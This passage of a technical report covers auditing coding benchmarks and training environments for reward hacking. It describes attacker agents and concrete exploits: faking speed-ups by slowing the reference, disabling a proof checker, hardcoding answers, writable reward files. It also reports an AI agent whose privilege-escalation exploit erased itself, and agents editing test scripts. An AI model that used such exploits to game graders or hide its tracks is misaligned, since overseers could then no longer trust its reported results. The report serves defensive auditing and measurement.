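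Some attackers solved the task legitimately despite their instructions. In the second round, Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 1,027 of 2,462 attempts (42%), compared with 38 of 2,163 (2%) for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A legitimate solution does not show whether the grader would accept a dishonest one. Builders should therefore record these attempts separately from failed attacks, or they may conclude that a grader is secure when the attacker was only reluctant to exploit it.

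The attacks in Terminal Wrench found 14 hackable tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 but missed a larger problem, the lack of isolation between agent and grader. BenchJack exploited it to pass nearly all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench. The attackers in Terminal Wrench saw one task at a time and none of the grading code, so a low hack count from such attacks doesn't rule out a flaw in the harness.

These counts all apply to particular benchmark versions. Roth and colleagues note that version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench revised 28 of the 89 tasks after a community review. Terminal-Bench's maintainers say in *Continuous Benchmarks* that they want users to report bugs and that updates should be frequent, so a hack rate reported without a version number will soon be hard to interpret.

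### Attacks that mostly failed

Rajan had much less success against newer benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had one attempt at each of 61 tasks and passed none. Its instructions were to work out how the grader operated, build an imitation of it and try at least three families of attack.

However, the ban on tampering with the grading ruled out the method BenchJack used to defeat most of its targets. The result is therefore good evidence that these graders resist plausible fakes, but it provides almost no evidence about the security of the harness.

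In a separate set of attacks, the same model saw the tests and passed one of the 67 Terminal-Bench-Science tasks. That task's grader generated its hidden data from a fixed random seed, so the attacker could reproduce it. The maintainers have since fixed this.

On Terminal-Bench 4.1, Sonnet 5.5 attacked each of 62 tasks once without seeing the tests and once after reading them. It found hacks for only two tasks, both after reading the tests. In one, a secret message came from a set of sentences that the agent could read. In the other, Sonnet 5.5 disabled part of a program that checks mathematical proofs.

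Rajan then asked for attacks on the harness itself. Attempts to subvert the test runner, the reward file and the files passed to the grader all failed, and only the proof-checker exploit worked.

### Design or effort?

These failures could mean that Terminal-Bench 4.1 is better designed or that the attacker didn't try hard enough. Some evidence supports each explanation.

In favour of design, the same model with the same two kinds of attack hacked 23 of 100 tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2 and 9 of 112 in DeepSWE, another coding benchmark. The attacker could therefore find exploits when the tests were weak. But it exploited the tests of individual tasks, which doesn't show that it could have broken a vulnerable harness.

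The number of hackable tasks found also depends on which model attacks. In Rajan's test of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 found 11 that were hackable. With the same prompt, Sonnet 5.5 found 28 or 29 in each of three runs, and 35 different ones across all three.

Zeng and colleagues provide the most useful comparison because they varied the design and the attacker's knowledge on the same tasks. They first attacked the original environments. They then moved each grader into a separate container, copied in only the files it was supposed to assess, and attacked again. The table shows the share of Claude Opus 5's attacks that succeeded before and after this separation.

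| What the attacker had | Terminal-Bench (102 tasks) | KernelBench (53 tasks) | SETA (155 tasks) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Only the task | 69.9% → 30.1% | 93.1% → 3.1% | 90.1% → 62.8% |
| Hints from published exploits | 95.4% → 18.3% | 67.9% → 3.8% | 98.7% → 39.1% |
| The grader's source code | 99.3% → 96.1% | 98.1% → 92.5% | 98.9% → 95.1% |

Zeng and colleagues took the SETA tasks from those already known to be hackable, and kept only tasks that passed their validity checks, so the rates for the original environments are not typical of each collection. The changes within each row are more informative than these rates.

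Separation worked well against attackers who relied on published exploits, many of which involve tampering with the environment the grader runs in. After separation, these attackers did worse on Terminal-Bench and SETA than attackers without hints, perhaps because the hints led them to try attacks that no longer worked.

But separation did very little against an attacker that could read the source code. Although the attacker could no longer tamper with the grader, it could see exactly what the grader checked and prepare files that would pass. Good isolation removes exploits that work across a whole family of tasks, but most individual tasks can still be hackable if their tests are weak.

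Reading the grader's source code helped one attacker exploit KernelBench, which scores an agent's program by how much faster it runs than a reference program. The attacker made the reference slower instead of improving its own program, and the grader reported a speed-up of more than 93,000 times. Zhong, Segal and colleagues note that an attacker could in principle have thought of this without the code, but none did in 49 attempts.

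Zhong, Segal and colleagues show the attacker the grader, even though a model in training usually can't see it. They do this to help a weaker attacker find exploits that a stronger model might later discover unaided. Training also involves far more attempts than any audit can make, which is another reason to give the attacker an advantage.

Better design is the more likely reason that harness attacks on Terminal-Bench 4.1 failed, because separation affects those attacks most. According to Zeng and colleagues, the maintainers also adopted an early version of the hacker-fixer loop, in which one agent attacks a grader and another repairs it. Testing Rajan's attacker on an older release with known harness flaws would help settle the question. If it failed there too, its failure on version 4.1 would be only weak evidence of better design.

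Adversarial testing before release can miss exploits. Zhong, Segal and colleagues report that each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 was attacked once and that humans reviewed the results. Later attackers still found hackable tasks. A builder who reports a failed attack should therefore state which model attacked, what that model could read and how many attempts it had.

### Containing the attacker

An agent told to attack a harness may also escape from it. In AgentBench, for example, the database grader runs some of the agent's answers as code, inside a container that can control the other containers on the machine. Wang, Li and colleagues show that an attacker could combine these two flaws to take over the host with a single answer. The builder won't know about such a combination beforehand, because the attack is meant to find it.

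Wang, Li and colleagues ran BenchJack's coding agent in its own container, without the special system privileges containers normally have. They also distribute BenchJack as a set of instructions for an ordinary coding agent. In that form, the agent has whatever tools and access the user's session allows, so containment is up to the user.

A container shares the host's kernel, so these attacks are safer to run in a disposable virtual machine. The machine should hold no passwords or access keys, and its network should reach only the model and any services the tasks need. If the tasks involve websites or databases, the agent should attack copies.

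The builder should also store the logs where the attacker can't change them. Buntz describes a case that Anthropic documented, in which Claude Mythos Preview couldn't solve a task directly and wrote an exploit to gain extra privileges. The exploit then erased itself, so a builder who looked only at the files left in the container could have missed it.

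## Confirming that a flagged exploit is real

When an attacking agent's patch passes the tests and the agent reports an exploit, the builder still doesn't know whether the task is faulty, because the patch may be a correct fix. If it is, the tests need no repair, and tightening them could make them reject honest work.

### Passing, different, wrong and hackable

Four findings are easy to confuse:

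- A patch passes if the task's tests accept it.
- A patch differs from the reference solution if the two behave differently on at least one input.
- A patch is wrong if it fails to do something that the task requires.
- A task is hackable if its grader accepts at least one patch that someone has confirmed to be wrong.

Running code can show that a patch passes or that it differs from the reference. Deciding that the patch is wrong also means judging what the instruction requires. The reference solution is an imperfect guide because its author had to make choices the instruction left open.

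A flagged exploit is hard to confirm when the patch could be a valid alternative fix. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task to add alerts to a monitoring program. The program should announce a recovery after a set number of successful checks, and each announcement includes a counter of those successes. The instruction doesn't specify whether to reset the counter before or after creating the announcement. The reference resets it first and reports 0. All seven patches in the audit passed the tests but reported 2, the number of successes that triggered the recovery. None of them was wrong, because the instruction allows either order.

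Other cases are debatable. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the reference patch changes how a web framework encodes apostrophes and updates a second function that has to decode them. A patch that changes only the encoding passes the tests, but the second function still decodes only the old format. *Probe to Generate* (2026) presents an agent's patch of this kind as faulty because it omits a necessary change. Rajan, whose attacker produced three patches with the same effect, calls them borderline. Treating such patches as faulty seems right, because they break something that used to work.

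Cases like these make automatic comparison hard to interpret. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) introduced PatchDiff, a tool that generates tests to expose differences between two patches. According to Yao and colleagues, reviewers in that work could confirm that fewer than three in ten of the differing patches they examined were incorrect, and they could not judge most of them either way.

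Exploits that attack the harness are much easier to confirm than those that rely on weak tests, which account for most of the difficult judgments. The builder can submit the exploit alone, leaving the faulty code untouched. If ordinary validation has shown that the unfixed code fails the tests, a pass can only come from the exploit, so nobody needs to compare two fixes.

### Comparing the text, then the behaviour

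Rajan's audit, first released in June 2026 and revised that November, confirms exploits by running them beside the reference. The check has four steps:

1. A script compares the patch's changed lines with the reference's, ignoring whitespace. It compares them again after removing comments and one trivial difference in how a function can return nothing. If the lines match, the attacker has submitted the true fix.
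2. For the remaining patches, Claude Opus 5.5 reads the issue, the reference and the unlabelled patches. It writes a probe script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and marks which of these inputs the issue describes.
3. The script runs twice on the reference. Rajan drops any input that gives different results in the two runs, since it would produce false differences.
4. The script runs once on each patch, in the task's own container. A patch that gives a different result on any remaining input counts as different from the reference.

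Rajan applied this to 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, saw the issue, the relevant tests and the first 30 lines of the reference. Its instructions were to pass the tests without solving the issue. Of the 127 patches Rajan ran, 25 passed, on 14 tasks.

The text comparison removed five of these patches. On three tasks, only the true fix had passed, so those tasks dropped out. The probes then found that 18 of the other 20 patches behaved differently from the reference, including at least one on each of the remaining 11 tasks. Some were plainly cheating. One changed the program's behaviour only while two particular tests were running, and another returned the same text whatever data it received.

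A person also read the patches, which gives four possible hackability rates for the same attack:

| What counts as a hackable task | Tasks (of 49) | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| An attacking patch passed | 14 | 28.6% |
| A passing patch behaved differently from the reference | 11 | 22.4% |
| A reader judged a passing patch to be a hack | 8 | 16.3% |
| A passing patch differed on an input that the issue describes | 4 | 8.2% |

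Rajan's main figure is 22.4%, because the paper requires only a difference in behaviour. This report requires a confirmed wrong patch, so 16.3% is the better figure here. The three tasks behind the difference include the apostrophe task, so a reader who judges patches more strictly could reasonably arrive at a rate slightly above 16.3%.

The 8.2% figure is probably too low, because the model that writes the probes can leave out an input that matters or fail to identify it as one the issue describes. In one task from an astronomy library, the attacker's patch changed the result of an example that the issue gives as working, but the probe recorded no difference on an input from the issue.

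The probes can show that two patches differ but can't prove them equivalent, since the patches may differ on inputs other than the dozen or so tested. *Decided or Open?* (2026) makes the same point about generated tests, which can prove a patch wrong but not correct. An audit of this kind may therefore miss some exploits and count some harmless differences as exploits, and these errors may not cancel out.

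The sample is also narrow. Rajan took the first 50 tasks in the dataset's order and dropped one whose reference failed in the harness. The remaining 49 tasks come from two of the benchmark's 12 software projects, so the rates may not hold for the other ten.

### A different attacker, a different rate

Claude Sonnet 5.5 hacked an average of 57.8% of the 49 tasks over three runs, while Sonnet 4 hacked 22.4% with the same prompt. The tests were identical, so a hackability rate depends on both the tests and the attacker.

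Harmless differences produced by the newer model seem unlikely to explain the increase, because the share of tasks with a difference on an input from the issue rose in about the same proportion, from 8.2% to 21.8%. But nobody read the 179 Sonnet 5.5 patches that differed from the reference, so there is no equivalent of the 16.3% figure for this attacker.

Rajan also ran Sonnet 5.5 without showing it any of the reference, which lowered the rate to 32.0%. The attacker also became much more likely to submit the true fix. Across three runs, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" (31%) matched the reference, compared with 6 of 141 (4%) when the excerpt showed it what to avoid. It labelled one of its patches a "minimal true fix".

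There are two likely reasons. When a bug needs only a small change, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the correct one. Sonnet 5.5 may also have memorised some of the fixes, since SWE-bench Verified is public and widely used. Either way, an audit that counts every pass as an exploit will make the tests look weaker than they are, especially when the attacker hasn't seen the reference.

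An attacker's description of its own patch is also poor evidence. This mattered in Rajan's audit of the R2E-Gym training tasks, where the probes couldn't run because the stored files contained only excerpts of the exploits. On two of the four tasks with passing exploits, the attacker's declared strategies matched the true fix, although one had "hardcode" in its name. Rajan's count for R2E-Gym is therefore a range. A builder should keep every passing patch in full.

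To compare two environment families, a builder needs to use the same attacker, prompt and number of attempts for both. The builder also needs repeated runs, because each of the three Sonnet 5.5 runs missed some tasks that the others hacked.

### Rewarded patches in training data

A hackability rate shows how many tasks an attacker can pass dishonestly. It doesn't show how much of the reward in a training set went to wrong work. In the notation used earlier for false passes, that share is

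P(r* = 0 | r̃ = 1)

which is the probability that an outcome is wrong, given that the grader rewarded it. Rajan estimated it by running the same execution check on public sets of agents' attempts. These came from agents working on the tasks, not from attackers, and the publishers had kept the attempts because they passed the tests.

The largest check used SWE-smith, a collection of tasks made by inserting bugs into working software. Its publishers released 5,016 attempts they had used to fine-tune a coding model. Rajan compared one attempt per task with the reference in 12 software projects and got a result for 873 attempts. Of these, 60.7% behaved differently from it on at least one input, and 19.4% did so on an input that the issue describes.

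Most of those differences were not clear mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the 169 attempts in the 19.4% group using a fixed set of rules. The review could clear attempts but not flag new ones. Claude classified 60 attempts as wrong, 91 as harmless and 18 as unclear. In 15 of the harmless cases, the agent had followed the issue more closely than the reference had, so the fault lay in the task.

| Training set | Attempts checked | Different on an input from the issue | Judged wrong |
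|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-smith | 873 | 169 (19.4%) | 60 (6.9%) |
| R2E-Gym | 485 | 81 (16.7%) | 26 (5.4%) |
| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | Not reported | 9 (2.3%) |

The tests rewarded wrong SWE-smith patches equally whether they looked like deliberate cheats or ordinary mistakes. One patch recognised the random seeds that the tests used and looked up stored answers, while another had a registry that loaded only 400 of its 589 entries.

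In R2E-Gym, 59% of attempts differed from the reference only on inputs that the issue doesn't describe, compared with 41% in SWE-smith. R2E-Gym's references are real changes to software projects, which programmers could have written in many ways, while SWE-smith's references undo an inserted bug. Builders can expect the same check to produce more harmless differences on tasks that allow more freedom in the solution.

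The lower rate for Open-SWE-Traces may reflect the counting method rather than better tests. An attempt counted only if two models agreed that it was wrong and a stricter review then confirmed it. Rajan left eight attempts unreviewed because only one of the two models had called them wrong. Counting all eight would raise the rate from 2.3% to 4.4%.

No person labelled any of these attempts. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reviewed the 169 SWE-smith attempts without seeing the first verdicts. It agreed on 56 of the 60 patches that the first review had called wrong and called another 32 wrong, so the rate is 6.4% if both reviews must agree and 10.5% if either is enough. The reviewers and the model that wrote the probes all belong to the same model family, so they may miss the same errors. The 12 SWE-smith projects were also not a random sample.

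The execution check also passes any fix an agent copied from the project's history, so these estimates leave out that kind of reward hacking.

### Why higher pass rates don't confirm an audit

If weak tests let wrong patches through, models should pass hackable tasks more often than other tasks. This suggests a way to confirm an audit without running any models, since public leaderboards already contain the results.

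Rajan examined 134 public submissions to SWE-bench. Their pass rates were 28.6 percentage points higher on the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had hacked in its first run than on other tasks that people had rated equally difficult. The gap was positive for 130 of the 134 submissions. When Rajan instead flagged random sets of tasks with the same mix of difficulty, at most 1 set in 2,000 produced a gap as large.

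Most of this gap comes from differences in how easy the tasks are to pass, so it supports the audit less strongly than it appears to. The attacker passed 32 tasks, whether by an exploit or the true fix, and these included all 28 hackable tasks. Flagging all 32 gives almost the same gap, 27.1 points. Some tasks are easier to pass than their rated difficulty suggests, and both honest models and attackers do better on them. A task that nobody can pass, perhaps because its tests demand something unstated, will never appear hackable and will lower the average for the unflagged tasks.

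Rajan therefore compared the flagged tasks with random sets that were also matched on whether the attacker could pass them. The gap was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.09). But when all three attacker runs were combined, tasks hacked in at least two runs had higher pass rates than the matched sets (*p* = 0.014). Weak tests probably raise scores a little, but the effect is hard to measure because 35 of the 39 tasks that the attacker passed in any run were also hackable, which leaves few to compare them with.

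The correlation can be misleading, as it was in an earlier version of the audit. The 14 tasks flagged in that version had a gap of 14.1 points, and the gap was positive for 123 submissions, but on three of those tasks every passing patch was a true fix. Removing the three tasks reduced the gap to 7.6 points. The large number of submissions didn't prevent this problem, because every model faced the same 49 tasks and a few unusual ones could shift all their scores together.

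### Held-out tests, file edits and judging models

The execution check needs a reference solution. Other detectors can work without one by looking at hidden tests, changed files or the agent's code.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three of these methods on 154 hard programming problems in which agents could read and edit the test files. The methods were holding back up to ten tests per problem, watching for edits to the test files, and asking language models to judge the final code. People then reviewed the flagged submissions.

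A submission that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones may contain memorised answers, or it may just have a bug. Fourteen submissions from three commercial coding agents fitted this pattern. Seven were hacks, and three used heuristics, such as solving small inputs properly and returning a fixed answer for large ones. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case.

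Three heuristic submissions also passed every hidden test without solving the general problem. The method does not count agents that try to cheat but still fail the visible tests. Such an agent usually earns no reward in training, but its attempt may show the builder an exploit that could work on another task.

File monitoring produced a different kind of false alarm. Gemini CLI sometimes deleted the test script after its correct solution had passed the tests, apparently to tidy up. In another case, it changed the test script but submitted code that would have passed anyway. Gabor and colleagues counted this as a hack, though comparing the code with a reference would have revealed nothing wrong. The edit is still worth investigating for a builder, because it shows that an agent can change the script.

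The judging models did best. GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 1% of submissions and missed 2 of 12 hacks (16.7%), a sample too small to give a precise miss rate. People mainly reviewed submissions that one of the detectors had flagged, so a hack that every detector missed would not be counted in that rate.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) reports much worse results from judging models. Its benchmark, TRACE, contains 517 long conversations between a user and a coding agent, 249 of them benign. A language model wrote the conversations, with instructions to make the hacks subtle, and three software engineers checked them. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it saw one conversation at a time and 63% when it saw several together.

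These scores are not the share of hacks that the judge found, though the paper sometimes describes them that way. They are macro F1 scores. For each class, hacks and benign conversations,

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

where *P* (precision) is the share of the judge's labels for that class that are correct, and *R* (recall) is the share of the class that the judge finds. The macro score is the average for the two classes. On the full set, a judge that called everything benign would score about 33%, and one that flipped a coin would score about 50%. A score of 45% is therefore very weak.

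Claude Opus 4.5 was right every time it reported a hack in a single conversation, but it missed most hacks. Judges also tended to report no hack when the user had accepted the result or the agent had openly described its shortcut.

Showing judges several conversations at once improved every model's score. A builder could do this easily, since reinforcement learning already produces groups of attempts at the same task. But a shared exploit may undermine the comparison, because judges were worse at identifying the type of hack when most of the conversations in a group were hacks. A builder would face that situation once a model had learned an exploit that works everywhere.

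The two studies' results probably differ because of the material. Judges in EvilGenie read short solutions to contest problems, where a table of stored answers is easy to see. TRACE has conversations of about 26 turns from many kinds of software work. Agents in training environments usually work over many turns, so the TRACE result is the safer guide, although its hacks are synthetic.

### A test for each suspicious patch

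TestJack combines a judging model with the execution of code. For each passing attempt, an audit agent breaks the instruction into separate requirements, looks for one that the patch may violate and writes a test for it. The test must satisfy three conditions:

- It checks something that the instruction requires.
- The reference solution passes it.
- The attempt under audit fails it.

A second agent then decides whether the first condition holds. It judges the test against the instruction and ignores the reference, so that a harmless choice by the reference's author doesn't become a requirement. If at least one test survives this check, the audit counts the attempt as refuted.

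This second review deals with a known weakness of tests based on the reference. *SWE-ABS* (2026) used the reference to strengthen the tests in SWE-bench Verified, and manual inspection found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on details of the reference fix. The paper calls this a 10.6% false-negative rate. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that 53 is a number of tasks, not the share of valid patches that the tests would reject.

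TestJack has a rule for requirements that are implied rather than stated. For each model, it checks whether most of the model's passing attempts fail the new test. If this is true of more than half the models, the audit attributes the failures to the instruction and doesn't refute any attempt on that basis. This keeps attempts from being refuted for missing a requirement that nobody could have guessed. It can also let a shared bad habit go unrefuted. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that models may recognise an implied requirement and skip it because no test rewards it.

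They audited 4,487 passing attempts by recent models on five benchmarks and refuted 1,545 of them (34.4%).

| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Refuted |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% |

One refuted patch on SWE-bench Pro was supposed to make a music server store the locations of album artwork. The official test checked only that the program could find the image files. The patch found them but never created the database column to store their locations, so the feature couldn't work. Tests already in the project would have caught this, but the benchmark didn't run them.

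DeepSWE supplied 80% of the refuted attempts, so the overall figure of 34.4% depends heavily on one benchmark. The 7.6% for SWE-bench Verified is not directly comparable to Rajan's much higher hackability rate of 57.8%, because Rajan asked whether an attacker could find any exploit on a task, while Yao and colleagues asked how often ordinary attempts were wrong.

Auditing every attempt is expensive, so Yao and colleagues also tried a cheaper version that writes tests for a few attempts and reuses them on all attempts at the same task. On three benchmarks, it cut the cost by 84.6% and found 72.4% of the attempts that the full audit had refuted. But the full audit had also refuted only 49.2% of the attempts that the cheaper version refuted. These rates compare one automated method with another, so they don't measure how often the full audit is wrong.

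### Two figures for DeepSWE

Rajan also audited passing attempts on DeepSWE and confirmed only 12 of 1,344 as wrong. That is 0.9%, compared with TestJack's 43.5%.

The two audits covered different work. Yao and colleagues used version 1.0 of the benchmark, while Rajan used version 1.1, left out tasks that already had fixes or exclusions, and looked only at the five highest-scoring models whose patches were available. Better tests and stronger models could each reduce the number of wrong passes.

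But most of the gap seems to come from what each audit counts as wrong. Rajan's probes found 542 attempts (40.3% of the total, close to TestJack's rate) that differed from the reference on a requirement stated in the instruction. Two models then screened these attempts separately, and both marked the same 47 as wrong. A stricter model review confirmed 12 of the 47, classed 20 as harmless and left 15 undecided.

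The 0.9% figure is a lower bound, as Rajan says. An attempt had to fail three reviews to count, and unsure cases counted as correct. New tests based on the 12 confirmed cases also rejected 19 other passing patches that no one had reviewed.

TestJack's 43.5% is more likely to be too high. It relies on a language model to decide whether a requirement follows from the instruction, and the cheaper version of the audit found ambiguous requirements in 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks. The true rate probably lies between the two figures, but neither audit can narrow the range much without human labels. The most useful next step would be a programmer review of a random sample of the attempts that the two methods judge differently.

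## Grouping tasks by provenance and tracking hack rates per template

Once someone has confirmed an exploit on one task, the builder needs to know which other tasks it works on. That depends on which part of the task is at fault and which other tasks share it. A provenance record lists where each part of a task came from, so the builder can look up the tasks that share the faulty part. These records also help the builder choose which tasks to check before training and track the hack rate for each template during training.

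The audits above mostly report rates for a whole benchmark, collection or set of software projects. AI companies may track rates per template internally, but the methods below come mainly from survey statistics, epidemiology and ordinary model evaluation, not published accounts of training.

### What to record for each task

| What to record | Example of a fault that its tasks would share |
|---|---|
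| Source repository or dataset | The answers are public |
| Generating model and prompt | The model writes rubrics that deduct points for admitting uncertainty |
| Template | The set-up script leaves the solution in a folder the agent can read |
| Grader version | The grader never reads one of the required fields |
| Container image | The image includes the project's later history |
| Harness version | The harness takes the reward from a file the agent can write |

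Each entry should identify the exact file contents, for example by a hash (a short code computed from them). Names and positions are less reliable because what they refer to can change. Rajan ran into this when a script looked up exploits by their position in a results file that a later run had overwritten. The script fetched 20 exploit texts, 19 of which differed from the verified ones, and nothing raised an error.

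The record should cover every piece of code between the agent's submission and the reward. In MLE-bench, each of the 75 competitions has its own scoring metric, but a single wrapper runs all of them, and it mishandles crashes. A record that listed only the metric would omit the wrapper and make the competitions look unrelated.

BenchJack, the attack system from Wang, Li and colleagues, keeps a basic provenance record. It lists each task with the file that defines it and links every flaw to the tasks it affects. A builder can see how widespread a flaw is, but not whether those tasks share a template, image or grader.

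### Rebuilding groups when the records are missing

Builders who buy or download tasks often get no provenance record. They can recover some of the provenance by comparing grader code. A script removes comments and spacing from each grader, replaces task-specific details such as file names and expected answers with placeholders, and hashes the result. Graders with the same hash probably came from the same template. The same method works on prompts if the script replaces the names and numbers that vary.

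If the script replaces too few details with placeholders, two copies of one grader will look unrelated. Replacing too many may hide the fault, since two graders can differ only in how large an error they tolerate. It is safest to store a hash of the original code as well.

Graders can also share a fault without looking alike, because they may call the same helper library. To find such links, the builder can run the same null agents and damaged reference solutions on every task and group the tasks that have the same pattern of passes. If 300 tasks with different-looking graders all accept a blank file and reject every other wrong submission, the graders probably share some code.

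### Crossing the groups to find the fault

Every task belongs to several groups at once. It has a template, a grader version, a container image and so on, and comparing hack rates across these groups can show which part is at fault. In this invented example, an attacker has tried 100 tasks for each combination of template and grader version:

| Template | Grader version 1 | Grader version 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
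| Spreadsheet repair | 2% | 31% |
| Log analysis | 1% | 28% |
| Database migration | 3% | 33% |

The overall hack rate is about 16% for every template, so grouping by template alone would not show the source of the hacks. The crossed table points to version 2 of the grader. If one row had been high in both columns, the likely cause would be the template. If only one cell had been high, the builder would check how that template and grader version interact.

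Real records usually lack some combinations of template and grader version. If every database task uses version 2 of the grader, the hack rates can't show whether the template or the grader is at fault. The builder can create the missing combination by running a few database tasks with version 1 and resubmitting the saved exploit. If the exploit now fails while the reference solution still passes, the fault is in version 2. This test is better evidence than a table of hack rates because only the grader has changed.

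In AgentBench, for example, BenchJack's exploit worked only on the database tasks. Wang, Li and colleagues traced it to those tasks' own code for processing results.

### Sampling by template

Suppose a family has 200 templates of equal size and one is flawed, so that it supplies 0.5% of the tasks. If a builder checks 50 tasks at random, the probability of missing the flawed template is

0.995^50 ≈ 0.78

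It would take 598 random checks to bring the probability of a miss below 5%.

Checking one task from each of the 200 templates will find the flaw if it affects every task in its template and the check can detect it. Checking 200 tasks chosen at random misses it 37% of the time. The advantage nearly disappears with only 50 checks, which find the flaw 25% of the time if each covers a different template and 22% of the time if the tasks are chosen at random. A builder with a small budget should start with the parts that have the fewest versions. A family with 200 templates might have only six container images and two grader versions, and eight well-chosen checks could cover all of them.

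Often a flaw affects only some of a template's tasks. If it affects a share *q* of them, the probability that *k* random checks within the template will find it is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

| Checks per template | *q* = 50% | *q* = 20% | *q* = 5% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| 3 | 88% | 49% | 14% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 89% | 40% |
| 30 | >99.9% | 99.9% | 79% |

These figures assume that a check never misses the flaw. If it catches the flaw only a share *s* of the time, *qs* replaces *q*. Rajan's three runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5 each found about 80% of the hackable tasks identified across all three. With *s* = 0.8 and *q* = 20%, ten checks find the flaw 83% of the time instead of 89%. The 83% is still optimistic because the formula treats misses as independent, whereas an attacker that never tries an exploit will miss it on every task.

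Sampling equally from each template distorts the overall hack rate when templates differ in size. The builder can correct this by weighting each template's rate *h_t* by *w_t*, its share of the training tasks:

overall hack rate = Σ *w_t* *h_t*

The closest published practice is sampling by software project. For Open-SWE-Traces, Rajan drew 400 rewarded attempts from 229 repositories, in proportion to each repository's share of the rewarded attempts. This gave a reasonable estimate of the overall rate of wrong fixes, 2.3% (95% interval 1.2% to 4.4%). But it averaged fewer than two attempts per repository, too few to tell whether any one repository is much worse than the rest. For the SWE-smith audit, Rajan used only 12 of 123 repositories and did not choose them at random, so even the overall rate may not apply to the other 111.

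### When a thousand tasks count as eleven

Tasks from the same template tend to pass or fail an audit together, so checking many of them adds less information than the number suggests. Survey statisticians measure this with the design effect, a formula that *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, takes from the statistician Kish:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

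Here *m* is the number of tasks checked per template and *ρ* is the correlation between tasks from the same template. When *ρ* is 0, two tasks from the same template are no more alike than two from different templates, and when it is 1, every template is either entirely hackable or entirely sound. Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the number of independent tasks that would provide as much information.

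For ten templates with 100 tasks each and *ρ* = 0.9, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.9 = 90.1, so the effective sample size is 1,000 / 90.1, or about 11.

| Tasks checked | *ρ* = 0.1 | *ρ* = 0.5 | *ρ* = 0.9 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 templates × 100 tasks | 92 | 20 | 11 |
| 10 templates × 200 tasks | 96 | 20 | 11 |
| 100 templates × 10 tasks | 526 | 182 | 110 |

Doubling the number of tasks per template gains almost nothing, while spreading the same 1,000 checks over 100 templates gives six to ten times as much information.

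The right value of *ρ* depends on the kind of flaw. Most of the flaws that BenchJack found affected either one task or all of them. Flaws in single tasks push *ρ* towards 0, and flaws in shared code push it towards 1. A builder can estimate *ρ* from an audit that finds some tasks flawed and others sound. An audit that finds every task sound gives no estimate, so the cautious choice is then to assume a high value. When an attacker fails on 1,000 tasks, the upper limit on its success rate is 0.3% if the tasks are independent, but about 24% if they are correlated enough to count as only 11 independent tasks.

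Language-model evaluation has the same problem. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for benchmarks whose questions come in related groups. The formula adds a term for each pair of questions in the same group:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (*s_ic* − *s̄*)(*s_jc* − *s̄*) )

where SE is the ordinary standard error, *n* is the number of questions, *s_ic* is the score on question *i* in group *c*, and *s̄* is the average score. If the questions in a group tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered error 3.05 times the ordinary one. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of about 9, so DROP's questions were worth about a ninth of their number.

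This method needs many groups. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb of about 50, but many environment families have fewer templates. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that, in simulations with small data sets, 95% intervals from either formula contained the true value less than 95% of the time. The ordinary formula also gives a zero-width interval when every result is the same, so an audit that found no hacks would appear to have no uncertainty. For independent tasks, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both of which avoid this problem. For grouped tasks, they use a Bayesian model in which each group has its own rate.

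Whether to apply the design effect also depends on whether the builder wants to draw conclusions about templates beyond those sampled. If the builder has sampled all ten templates and will never add another, differences between templates don't add sampling error. The effective sample of 11 matters when the ten represent templates that nobody has checked or written yet.

### Defining the hack rate of a template

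A hack rate is a fraction, and different choices of denominator can give very different results. For one template, two useful versions are

*h*_all = rewarded attempts that used an exploit / all attempts

*h*_rew = rewarded attempts that used an exploit / rewarded attempts

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a template's tasks early in training and earns reward on 40 of them, including 20 where it used an exploit. Then *h*_all is 2% and *h*_rew is 50%. Later, the model has become better at solving the tasks honestly and earns reward on 400 of 1,000 attempts, again including 20 exploits. *h*_all is still 2% because the exploit is as common as before, but *h*_rew has fallen to 5% because the model now earns most of its reward honestly.

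*h*_rew better shows what the optimiser is reinforcing, and *h*_all better shows how often the model uses the exploit. A builder should record both, and count the attempts in which the model tried an exploit but earned no reward. Those attempts don't belong in either numerator, but they may be the earliest sign that a model is looking for ways to bypass the grader.

*h*_rew also counts exploits that produce correct work, such as copied fixes, so it differs from the share of rewarded outcomes that are wrong.

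Like a hackability rate, a hack rate depends on which model or attacker made the attempts, and it can change between checkpoints of the same model. The builder should therefore label each rate with the model or attacker, the checkpoint, the prompt, and the detector, including its version and threshold.

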